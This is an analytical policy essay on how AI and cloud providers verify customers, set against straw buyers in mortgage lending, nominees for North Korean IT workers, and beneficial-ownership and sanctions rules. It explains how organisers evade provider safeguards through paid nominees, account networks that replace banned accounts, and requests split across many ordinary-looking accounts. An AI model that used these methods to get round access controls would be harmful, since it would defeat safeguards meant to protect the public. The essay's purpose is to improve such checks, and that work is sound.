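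Borrowers just above 620 defaulted within two years more often than those just below, even though their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The difference was roughly half a percentage point to one point, against an average default rate of 5%. The loans were otherwise alike, so Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

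Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this, arguing that industry practices and the loan data are both inconsistent with the idea that the cutoff reflects how easily loans could be sold. Keys and his co-authors had replied to an earlier version of this criticism, saying that it wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to government-sponsored mortgage companies. The Philadelphia study of hidden investors also gives some reason for doubt, because banks that kept their loans seemed no better at spotting false claims about occupancy. The effect is plausible, but this evidence does not establish its size, and nobody in the dispute studied cloud providers.

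Anthropic is a partial counterexample. The company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to NDTV's *Anthropic blocks AI model Claude access for firms*. This shows that a provider may refuse customers even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic says the decision went against its short-term interest, but it also campaigns for export controls and has its own models to protect from copying. A company that only rents out chips has less reason to refuse customers.

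### Why the duty might fall on the provider

In principle the organiser should pay for the harm, since he could prevent it simply by not doing it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept this as the starting point but note that wrongdoers online are often hard to identify, beyond the reach of US law, or unable to pay. A nominee may be easier to find, but a building worker who verified an account for a small fee cannot pay for $200,000 of harm from a cyberattack.

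The law then has to decide when to hold people liable for a wrong they did not commit but could have stopped. Kraakman (1986) examines this question in *Gatekeepers*, and his examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, apply it to internet service providers when some of their subscribers spread computer viruses. They argue that third-party liability is worth considering if the wrongdoers are out of reach or the parties cannot allocate responsibility by contract. The case is stronger if the third party is well placed to detect or deter the wrong, or if its business unavoidably imposes costs on outsiders that its prices should reflect.

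Providers fit this description fairly well. They can measure use and cut off access, and the victims have no contract with them. Spier and Van Loo call such victims "involuntary bystanders" and consider the case for liability strongest when bystanders are harmed. Customers who fear for their own safety may leave a dangerous platform, which gives its owner a reason to improve it. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack cannot protect itself by cancelling a subscription to the AI model the attacker used, and the provider's other customers may never hear of the attack.

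But a company's ability to stop a wrong is not enough reason to require it to do so. Lichtman and Posner note that a telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers' calling patterns. They think it probably should not have to, because monitoring would reduce privacy and disrupt legitimate calls. A rule for AI accounts has to be judged the same way, by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the number of innocent customers the check would affect.

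### Does the comparison with lending mislead?

One objection is that a provider can tolerate mistakes. It supplies computing by the hour, whereas a mortgage lender hands over $270,000 in a single day and cannot get it back. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) relied on the provider's power to cut customers off when they advised the government not to ban whole countries from renting. They preferred identity checks on the largest users and restrictions aimed at particular organisations. On this view, a nominee gives the organiser only as much computing as the organiser can use before the provider notices.

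How much closing an account prevents depends on the job. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if the provider closes an account on day 20 of a 30-day training run, the organiser may already have downloaded the copy from day 19 and can finish the work elsewhere. If the account gives access to an AI model, closing it stops further harm, but the organiser keeps every answer he has already received.

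Being able to buy in small amounts also helps the organiser. A straw buyer has to borrow enough for a whole house, but an organiser can divide requests to an AI model among thousands of accounts that each look ordinary. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic on the networks it found: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." Training is harder to divide, because the chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly. Heim and Egan nevertheless expected some customers to spread their work over several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They suggested that providers compare records using methods that reveal only customers who are also heavy users elsewhere.

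The other objection is harder to answer. A person who hides behind a straw buyer has usually had someone lie to the lender, and the study of hidden investors linked one kind of lie to a much higher default rate. No comparable study shows that people who share AI accounts are more dangerous than people who don't, and Qian's description of the Chinese market suggests that many people who share accounts are harmless.

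Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 500 have a hidden user and 20 are used by someone dangerous. Even if all 20 are among the 500, the other 480 are harmless, so a provider that closed every account with a hidden user would be wrong 24 times out of 25. A lender that refuses a loan because someone else will be making the payments is much more likely to be right.

The provider might not care about those 480 customers. Neal Katyal, a law professor, warned that an internet company earns so little from a risky subscriber that it would rather drop him than accept liability for what he does. Lichtman and Posner reply that the problem arises because the company does not receive the wider benefit to society of having people online. They would retain the duty of care and use a tax break or subsidy to keep people connected. That works for someone who leaves because the price went up, but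 it does nothing for a student whom the provider turns away because she cannot prove who she is or lives in the wrong country.

A threshold works better, at least for computing. Heim and Egan supported checks on customers training models with more than 10^26 operations, nearly 39 times the computation in the earlier example of 1,000 chips rented for 30 days. Only a few organisations need that much, and it is reasonable to make them say who will use it. A usage threshold would not work as well for access to AI models, because a few dozen requests might be enough to help with an attack. A rule-writer could instead require the actual user's identity only for the most dangerous capabilities, and leave alone the cousins who share a subscription.

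## Checking the person or organisation that opens the account

As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI ask most customers for little information, and someone who wants help with ordinary programming may never have to show a document. They ask for much more from the few customers who want a model with fewer restrictions. For example, a security tester who wants help attacking a client's network, with the client's permission, has to show who they are, whom they work for and that they do this kind of work.

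### Ordinary accounts

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be checked when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports a narrower account from a spokesperson, who said in April 2026 that the checks applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June the company said that its new privacy policy concerned a small subset of accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the check gave their users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. The wave of checks in Russia in October suggests either that Anthropic now checks more widely or that it flags many accounts there.

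Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the updated policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers only consumer accounts. ThePrint reported that the policy allows the company to collect an image of the user's ID and the details printed on it, a photo or video of the user, and a template of their facial geometry. Persona holds the ID and selfie, but Anthropic can look at the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Organisations go through a separate business check, in which they give a legal name, an address and a registration number, and the person applying on their behalf shows an ID. In June Anthropic described a check for individuals only.

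Anthropic was banning accounts on a large scale before it asked any user for a passport. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Checking the identity of a flagged account's holder does not explain the behaviour that led to the flag. For example, if a provider flags an account for sending the same requests as hundreds of others, a selfie shows that a real person is willing to be identified as the account holder, but not why the account sent those requests. If staff restore the account because of the selfie alone, an organiser can get it back by having a nominee take one.

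OpenAI may require a business check, an identity check or both before a customer can use certain models and features. In the business check, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may compare the applicant's details with official registration or tax records. It may also ask how the organisation uses or plans to use OpenAI's models, and request evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. The identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie.

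OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so an organiser who wants 1,000 verified accounts has to find 1,000 people. At 5,000 roubles each, a price Russian intermediaries reportedly charge, that would cost 5 million roubles. The rule doesn't stop an organiser who needs only one account.

A company with 200 developers may go through the business check only once. In April 2025 an analyst named Litan told IT Brew that OpenAI's method was simpler than Microsoft's, which ties into a business's own sign-in system (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025). She said that OpenAI was verifying organisations, which was "not individual user verification", and she thought the risk of misuse called for profiling users as well.

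### Applying for a less restricted model

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model for customers whom the company has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Because vetted customers get abilities that the company withholds from everyone else, a nominee who passes the vetting is worth much more to an organiser than one who opens an ordinary account.

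Security workers apply through a scheme that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Individuals and organisations can apply by passing the identity or business check and describing their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a company's systems to find their weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and the target is two weeks.
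- Specialized Access covers the testing of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can rely on one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with somebody else, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. But it accepts the applicant's word on other points, including whether the firm runs background checks on staff and controls their devices.

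OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing, which individuals cannot apply for. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui* requires a business customer to guarantee that its answers are true, report any material change, and not share or sell its access without written consent. Anthropic likewise approves a customer at first only for work on the customer's own systems. Serving clients requires separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients send requests to the model themselves.

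Biology programmes put more weight on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services, accepts only select institutions and considers their biosafety and security controls. In August 2026 Anthropic was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

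The table sets out how far each kind of evidence gets a provider.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original government ID | The document looks genuine and is in date | Whether the person it names is acting for someone else |
| Live selfie | The person in front of the camera matches the document | Who will use the account tomorrow |
| Company name and registration number, checked against official records | A company with those details exists | Who owns it and whether it does any real work |
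| Proof of authority to apply | The company lets this person act for it | Who gives the company its instructions |
| Certificates, accreditations and test reports | Someone at the firm has relevant skills or experience | Whether that person will be the one using the model |
| Signed statement of purpose | The applicant has committed to an account that the provider can test later | Whether it is true |

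### Why a better document check does not help

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a provider. Of these, 9,700 are honest, 200 are using stolen or invented identities, and 100 are willing nominees. The check passes 98% of honest applicants and fails the rest because they have damaged documents or poor cameras. It also passes 98% of nominees, who have the same kinds of documents and cameras, but only 20% of people with false identities.

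| | Applicants | Pass the check | Pass a much better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,700 | 9,506 | 9,506 |
| Stolen or invented identity | 200 | 40 | 2 |
| Nominee | 100 | 98 | 98 |

The better check catches 99% of false identities but has no effect on nominees. Nominees make up a third of bad applicants before any check, 71% of those who pass the ordinary check, and 98% of those who pass the better one. Better document checks may increase the number of nominees, since organisers who can no longer use forged papers have a reason to pay real people to act as nominees.

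A question can separate nominees from honest customers only if the two groups tend to answer it differently. "Is this your passport?" is a poor one because both groups can truthfully answer yes.

### Americans who lent their names to North Korean workers

Employers have encountered nominees of this kind in a series of US criminal cases. Sanctions bar North Korean IT workers from American jobs, so they apply for remote positions while posing as people in the United States. They need someone there to receive the employer's laptop and often to supply a name. In the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, which concerns a fraud on more than 300 companies, an FBI official said such schemes cannot succeed without the help of "willing U.S. citizens".

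Minh Vong of Maryland let a man in Shenyang, China, who was probably North Korean, work under his name. In January 2023 the man applied as Vong for a software job open only to US citizens. Two months later Vong attended an online interview with the company's chief executive and showed his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. Vong installed remote access software on the company's laptop, and the man in Shenyang did the work. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Vong got jobs at at least 13 companies between 2021 and 2024, and they paid him over $970,000. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

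Three other men went through stricter checks. Jason Salazar, Audricus Phagnasay and Alexander Travis, an active-duty soldier, let overseas workers use their names and helped them get past video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Eight companies sent Travis laptops, believing they were hiring him, The Record reported. Fingerprints are among the strongest evidence of identity, but they were no use here because they came from the man whose name was being used.

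Most of the victims in the larger cases had not agreed to the use of their identities. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince hosted laptops at homes in Nashville and New York, which provided an address for workers who held jobs under stolen or false identities, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

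| Case | Name on the job | Companies deceived | Money paid for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vong (sentenced December 2025) | His own | At least 13 | More than $970,000 |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay (March 2026) | Their own | At least eight, for Travis alone | About $1.28 million |
| Wang and Wang (April 2026) | At least 80 stolen identities | More than 100 | More than $5 million |
| Knoot (May 2026) | A stolen identity, "Andrew M." | At least four | More than $250,000 |
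| Prince and others (May 2026) | Stolen and false identities | More than 64 | More than $943,000 |

A live comparison of face and passport might have caught many of the stolen identities, but Vong would have passed it. The cases include only people whom investigators caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often nominees succeed. They do show that a nominee can go undetected for years even with an employer, which has more chances than an AI provider to notice that the person doing the work is not the person it interviewed.

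Among the nominees, Travis received at least $51,397, while Salazar earned about $4,500 and Phagnasay about $3,450. The court ordered Phagnasay to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times what he is known to have made. The employers in Knoot's case got some work for the wages they paid, but they also spent more than $500,000 on auditing and repairing their systems, about twice those wages.

The three men also helped the workers get around the identity rule for opening bank accounts. The workers had their wages sent to accounts in the men's names, and most of the money then went overseas. Investigators call someone who passes on money in this way a money mule. The account holders were again real people who had agreed to the arrangement. Three cases can't show how many mule accounts banks refuse, but they suggest that nominees are a problem for banks as well as for employers and AI companies.

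### Questions that are harder for a nominee

Vong's passport was genuine, but his résumé falsely claimed a degree and 16 years' experience as a software developer. Gerut (2025) reported that he worked in a nail salon. A call to the university would have exposed the false degree, which no passport check could have done.

A provider can likewise ask whether the applicant could plausibly need what they are ordering. Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access are a fairly good test of this. A building worker cannot supply an accreditation or a client reference, so the organiser must recruit from the much smaller group of people who can. A professional tester also has a career to lose and is likely to want more than a few thousand roubles. But a corrupt or heavily indebted tester would still pass, because their credentials are real.

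Asking about purpose helps only if the answer is specific enough to check. A provider learns nothing from "research", but if a student says she needs 50 chips for a named professor's course, staff can ask the professor. A provider could also ask whether anyone outside the applicant's organisation will direct the work or receive the results. A university purchasing department or a contractor can say yes and name the user. A nominee has to admit the arrangement or lie, and if the nominee signs a false answer, prosecutors have a specific statement to disprove, as they do with a straw buyer. The question might also alert an applicant whom the organiser has misled.

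The source of payment gets less attention, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of what to prepare for verification mentions it. Asking for bank statements before selling a $20 subscription would be absurd, but large computing orders warrant more scrutiny. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 1,000 chips rented for 30 days in the earlier example would cost $2.16 million. A student or a new consultancy should be able to explain where that money comes from. One bank account paying for several customers who claim to be unrelated is also a red flag.

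All these questions also turn honest people away. In the example of 10,000 applicants, suppose that asking for evidence of competence stops 70% of the nominees who passed the document check and 10% of the honest applicants. That would be about 69 nominees and 951 honest people, or about 14 honest people for every nominee. This would be too many for an ordinary subscription, but it may be acceptable for a model that can help attack a power grid, especially since Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its public models and reapply after seven days. Staff time also limits how much can be checked, and Red Team reviews are already taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

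### Checks at the time of use

A nominee who passes one selfie check can pass another only if they are still available and willing. Someone who took a single payment on a building site has no reason to answer when the provider asks again, and the organiser may not know where to find them. Repeated checks at unpredictable times force the organiser to keep paying the nominee. Such checks would not have hindered Vong, who earned money for as long as the arrangement lasted.

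OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key for login, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another device. The identity check connects a person to the account, and the key protects the account afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. If a user turns off the required security settings, OpenAI can withdraw access and make them verify their identity again. After finding a fault in its own verification process, OpenAI also removed some individuals' access and told them to reapply.

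A security key is a good defence against a thief who has stolen a password, and it makes sharing one account among many people awkward. But it relies on the account holder wanting to keep others out, which a nominee doesn't. In the North Korean laptop cases, for example, employers saw a computer they owned connecting from the American address where they had sent it, but a resident had installed software that let someone in China operate it.

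The stricter programmes also make API keys harder to pass around. For Defense Access, Anthropic accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will accept no keys, and customers will have to use a system that issues temporary credentials to their own software. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most restricted models, only from internet addresses on an approved list. With these controls, a leaked or resold key soon stops working or never works. But whoever runs the approved systems can still decide whose requests go through them.

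The same is true of limits on users. Under Red Team Access, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application, and if it has more than 75 users, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. But the customer's administrator chooses the users. In effect, Anthropic checks the organisation and relies on it to check its people, which is reasonable for a bank with a real security department. If an organiser secretly controls the company, the administrator works for the organiser, and the provider can find that out only by asking who is behind the company.

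## Tracing a company to the people behind it: the rules in finance

Since 2018, US banks have had to ask most company customers for the names of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. A company's share register may not list these people, because a shareholder can be another company or a nominee. Bank regulators have fairly good methods for tracing ownership through a chain of companies, but those methods do very little to identify the person behind a nominee.

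### Ownership and control

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standard. This intergovernmental body assesses more than 200 jurisdictions on how well they can find the people behind companies. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to have adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on beneficial owners. A person can qualify as a beneficial owner through ownership, usually by holding a large enough share of the company, or by controlling it in another way, such as through a right to appoint the board. Countries choose their own ownership threshold, but FATF caps it at 25%.

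The US customer due diligence rule of 2016 tests for both ownership and control. A bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The bank therefore has to identify at most five people, since no more than four can each own 25%.

A company with five equal shareholders has no owner under this test, because each holds 20%. The bank records only a manager, whom the company chooses. An organiser can stay under the threshold by putting a fifth of the shares in each of five friends' names. Lowering the threshold makes this a little harder. At 15% he would need seven friends, and at 10% he would need eleven.

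The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to create a national database of company owners, has a wider control test. It covers everyone who exercises substantial control over a company. That could include an adviser with no shares or title who makes the important decisions, though he would appear in the database only if someone reported him.

### Working out a share through a chain

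Suppose a woman holds 60% of company A, and company A holds 40% of company B. Does she own enough of B to count?

One method multiplies the holdings along the chain:

**60% × 40% = 24%**

She is just below the threshold. The other method attributes A's whole stake to its majority owner, which puts her well above the threshold at 40%. Multiplication measures her economic interest, since she would get 24 cents of each dollar that B paid out if A passed everything on. Attribution better measures her power, because with 60% of A she can normally decide how A votes its entire 40% stake in B.

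If she holds stakes in B in more than one way, the results are added. If she also held 10% of B in her own name, her total would be 34% by multiplication and 50% by attribution.

The two methods' results differ more as the chain gets longer. The table shows a person who holds 51% of the top company, which holds 51% of the next, and so on.

| Links between the person and the company | Share by multiplication | Share by attribution |
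|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 51% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 51% |

By the third link, multiplying the stakes gives him far less than 25%, although he can outvote everyone else at every level. An organiser could add a link for a few hundred dollars, so a rule based only on multiplication would be easy to avoid.

British law uses attribution, which treats someone with a majority stake in a company as holding whatever shares that company holds. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, generally multiplies the stakes along each chain of ownership and adds the results, but it has a separate provision for chains that mix ownership with control. Under that provision, the woman in the example is a beneficial owner of B because she controls A, and A holds more than 25% of B.

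Long chains also slow investigators down. In its rule on access to the ownership database, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2023) cited 2019 testimony to Congress by an FBI official, Steven D'Antuono. He said that getting ownership records took anywhere from a few weeks to many years, and much longer if they were abroad. An investigator who got them might find another company listed as the owner and have to start again. But investigators can at least follow a chain to the people behind it if the register entries are true, because each entry leads to the next.

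### The 50% rule in sanctions law

Under US sanctions law, the question is whether particular people own a company, which is easier to answer than who owns it. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, keeps lists of blocked persons, whose property Americans must freeze. Under OFAC's guidance of August 2014, a company is also blocked if one or more blocked persons own 50% or more of it in total, directly or indirectly.

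OFAC adds up blocked persons' holdings, so several small stakes can block a company. It also uses attribution, which means that if blocked persons own at least half of a company, every stake that company owns counts towards the total. Suppose the woman who holds 60% of A is blocked, and a man called Quinn holds 10% of B.

| Situation | Blocked share of B | Is B blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the woman is blocked | 40%, through A | No |
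| She and Quinn are both blocked | 40% + 10% = 50% | Yes |
| Both are blocked, but Quinn has sold 1% of B to a friend who is not | 40% + 9% = 49% | No |

A bank applying the 25% test would not record Quinn, whose 10% stake decides the outcome here. OFAC can add stakes together because it has a list of the people whose stakes count, but a bank meeting a new customer doesn't know which small shareholders are connected. Some laws try to deal with this. In Britain, for example, shareholders who have agreed to use their votes together are each treated as holding the combined total.

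The last row depends on whether Quinn's sale was real. If the friend is holding the 1% on Quinn's behalf, Quinn still owns it and B is still blocked, even though the register shows Quinn with only 49%. Control alone does not block a company under the 50% rule, though OFAC urges caution in dealing with companies that a blocked person controls.

### A sole shareholder with a secret agreement

Suppose a clerk named Lee is the only registered shareholder and the only director of a company. The organiser keeps two papers in a drawer. One is Lee's promise to vote as instructed and to hand over the shares on request. The other is a share transfer form that Lee has signed but not dated. Multiplication, attribution and adding up all put Lee's ownership at 100%, and a threshold of 10% or even 1% would not change that result.

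The legal definitions of ownership cover nominee arrangements. The US bank rule includes ownership through any contract, arrangement or understanding, so the organiser is a beneficial owner. The Corporate Transparency Act excludes a person acting as a nominee from its definition of a beneficial owner, so the company has to report the person behind the nominee. British law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person they are held for. A lawyer who read the private paperwork could immediately identify the owner under these rules.

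The bank doesn't see those papers. It asks the company, whose only director is Lee. Under the 2016 rule, the bank may rely on what the company tells it about its owners unless it knows of facts that reasonably call the answer into question. The bank then has to verify that Lee is a real person, which he is, but not that he is the true owner.

*Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when a business applies to accept card payments, confirming who the disclosed owner is does not prove that the disclosure was complete. Its authors work for ChainIT, which has a verification product to promote, but this argument does not depend on the product. They also warn that two data suppliers repeating the same error do not confirm each other. If both suppliers copied Lee's name from a form that Lee filed, the bank has paid both for information that came only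 from Lee.

A bank can do better by asking about facts that the agreement would have to change, such as who put up the money to start the company, who can sign for its bank account, and who gets the profits. Lee may also struggle to explain what the company does. An organiser can prepare him for these questions, as the North Korean workers' American helpers prepared for interviews, but every prepared answer is another statement that somebody can later check.

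Banning nominee shareholders would be wrong, because many have legitimate uses. Brokers routinely hold shares in their own names for thousands of investors, and some owners have good reasons for privacy, such as hiding from a violent former husband. FATF instead asks countries to prevent misuse, for example by making nominees disclose that they are nominees and whom they act for. That works well for brokers and law firms, which can lose their licences if they break the rules. It works less well for Lee, who has no licence and whom the organiser is paying to keep quiet.

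| Rule | Ownership line | Does control count without ownership? | Treatment of nominees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | 25% or more | Yes, but the bank needs only one manager | The person behind the nominee is the owner; the bank may rely on the company's answer |
| UK register | More than 25% | Yes | The nominee's shares count as the other person's |
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 25% or more | Yes | Nominees must disclose whom they act for |
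| US sanctions | 50% or more, for all blocked persons together | No | Secretly held shares count, if anyone discovers them |

### The United States closes most of its ownership database

An official register would at least give a bank something to compare with the company's own answer. In the United States, companies register with states and tribes, most of which do not ask who the beneficial owners are. FinCEN wrote in 2023 that investigators could search some commercial databases or obtain what banks had collected, but that banks did not send their ownership data to any central database. The new database was supposed to fill that gap.

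It did so only briefly. In March 2025 FinCEN issued *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule that exempted American companies from reporting. A final rule made the change permanent on 14 August 2026. As Troutman Pepper Locke explain, the duty now applies only to entities formed under foreign law that have registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction. These entities do not have to report owners who are US persons.

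FinCEN will also delete the information US persons have already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule removed a burden on millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to challenge the rule. They argue that it exempts 99.9% of the businesses the act was meant to cover, and that FinCEN plans to delete the old data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The 99.9% is the plaintiffs' figure, but the exemption does cover every company formed in the United States. The states have asked the federal court in Oregon to halt the deletion while the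 case proceeds, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting the data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

The act is still law, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases against it. But for now, an organiser who forms a company in Delaware or Wyoming need not tell FinCEN who owns it. If he uses a foreign company with an American nominee as its shareholder, the law requires the company to report any foreign beneficial owner behind the nominee. A company that does not report that owner looks the same as one with an honest American owner, which has nobody to report.

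Investigators have lost a way to check whether Lee also appeared in the records of forty other companies, and a false report to the database would have been an offence in itself. But the database was never a reliable way to find nominees, because it would have recorded Lee's name just as a bank would. Private companies outside finance have lost less, because the law never gave them access. FinCEN planned to open the database to government agencies, financial regulators, and financial institutions with a duty to check their customers, but not to cloud or AI providers.

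### Fewer questions from banks, and none about cash house sales

With the database mostly closed, the banks' own enquiries matter more, and FinCEN has reduced those too. Until 2026 a bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened an account. On 13 February FinCEN relaxed this for banks, mutual funds, brokers and dealers, according to DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026). As FinCEN set out the new terms, an institution has to do it on only these occasions:

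- when the company opens its first account there;
- when the institution knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when its own risk-based procedures for following up on customers require it.

Suppose a company tells its bank in 2026 that its founder owns it, and she secretly sells it in 2027. When the company opens another account there in 2028, the bank no longer has to ask who owns it, unless it has reason to doubt the earlier answer or its own procedures require it to check again. If the bank did ask, the company might lie. But someone would have to give a false answer on a particular date, and an employee unwilling to do that might tell the truth.

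The relief makes less difference when a nominee was in place from the start, because Lee would give the same name at the fifth account as at the first. Banks must still monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions.

Cash purchases of homes had escaped most of these checks, because no lender has to examine a buyer who has no mortgage. In 2024 FinCEN issued a rule that would have required settlement agents and other professionals who close sales to report the people behind companies and trusts that bought homes without a mortgage. Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck it down on 19 March 2026. The law required the transactions covered by the rule to be suspicious, and LTAMS's *FinCEN Appeals Ruling Against Residential Real Estate Rule in Texas* quotes his reasoning that some criminals' use of cash sales "does not make such transactions categorically 'suspicious'".

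FinCEN filed its appeal on 11 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. Two other judges have rejected challenges to the rule, according to FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so the law is unsettled. But nobody has to file reports while the Texas order is in force, and if FinCEN wins the appeal, it will not ask for the reports missed during that time.

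The rule would not have caught the straw buyer with the $300,000 house anyway. FinCEN's *RRE Requirement Fact Sheet* states that no report is due when the buyer is an individual or the purchase is financed with a mortgage, and both exemptions applied to her. Leaving mortgaged purchases to lenders is sensible if they know who their borrowers are acting for. But the exemption for individuals also lets an organiser avoid the rule by using a person instead of a company as the buyer.

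### Europe asks nominees to identify themselves

The EU and the UK have gone the other way. The EU regulation will replace member states' separate definitions with a common set. The European Commission can set a lower ownership threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for riskier kinds of company. Nominee shareholders and directors will have to tell the company whom they act for, and the company will have to report this to the national register.

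In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to open those registers to the general public, because it considered public access a disproportionate interference with privacy. Newer EU law gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. A business checking a customer may have to rely on an extract that the customer supplies.

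Britain has had a free public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. For years Companies House, the agency that runs it, accepted almost anything companies filed. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the agency power to query and reject filings. In November 2025 the agency began requiring new directors and people with significant control to verify their identities, and existing ones had to do so over the next twelve months. The act also lets ministers make regulations to help identify who has significant control when a nominee holds the shares.

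Verification should remove invented owners, but it has the same weakness with nominees as the passport check on a Claude account. Lee can truthfully verify his identity, and the register will still list him as the owner of a company he does not control. His entry may even be harder to tell from an honest one than before, because both now carry proof of identity.

Requiring nominees to identify themselves depends on their honesty, but it can still help. Some people lend their names casually and would stop if they were asked plainly on a form whether they were acting for someone else.

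### Asking thousands of firms for an untraceable company

International standards call for firms that set up companies for clients to obtain certified proof of identity, such as a notarised copy of a passport. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms follow this standard by posing as customers, and reported the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,000 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible. They recorded whether the firm replied, whether it refused, and which identity documents it asked for.

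The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so that they could compare their effects. Some of the supposed customers came from countries with little corruption, and others from places known for corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and in some the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy.

Among firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in places known as tax havens, such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey, were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Firms asked for certified documents much less often when the customer offered extra money.

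An organiser doesn't need most firms to be careless. If 22% of replies involve no documents, and firms behave independently, the chance of finding at least one such firm among three replies is

**1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53%**

With ten replies, it is about 92%. An average compliance rate therefore makes a market where customers can shop around look safer than it is.

The experiment is strong evidence about what firms asked for at the time. Random assignment makes the comparisons between emails fair, and the firms did not know they were being tested. Non-replies are harder to interpret, because those firms may have been wary, busy or closed. The researchers also stopped before buying companies through these enquiries, so a few of the careless firms might have asked for documents later.

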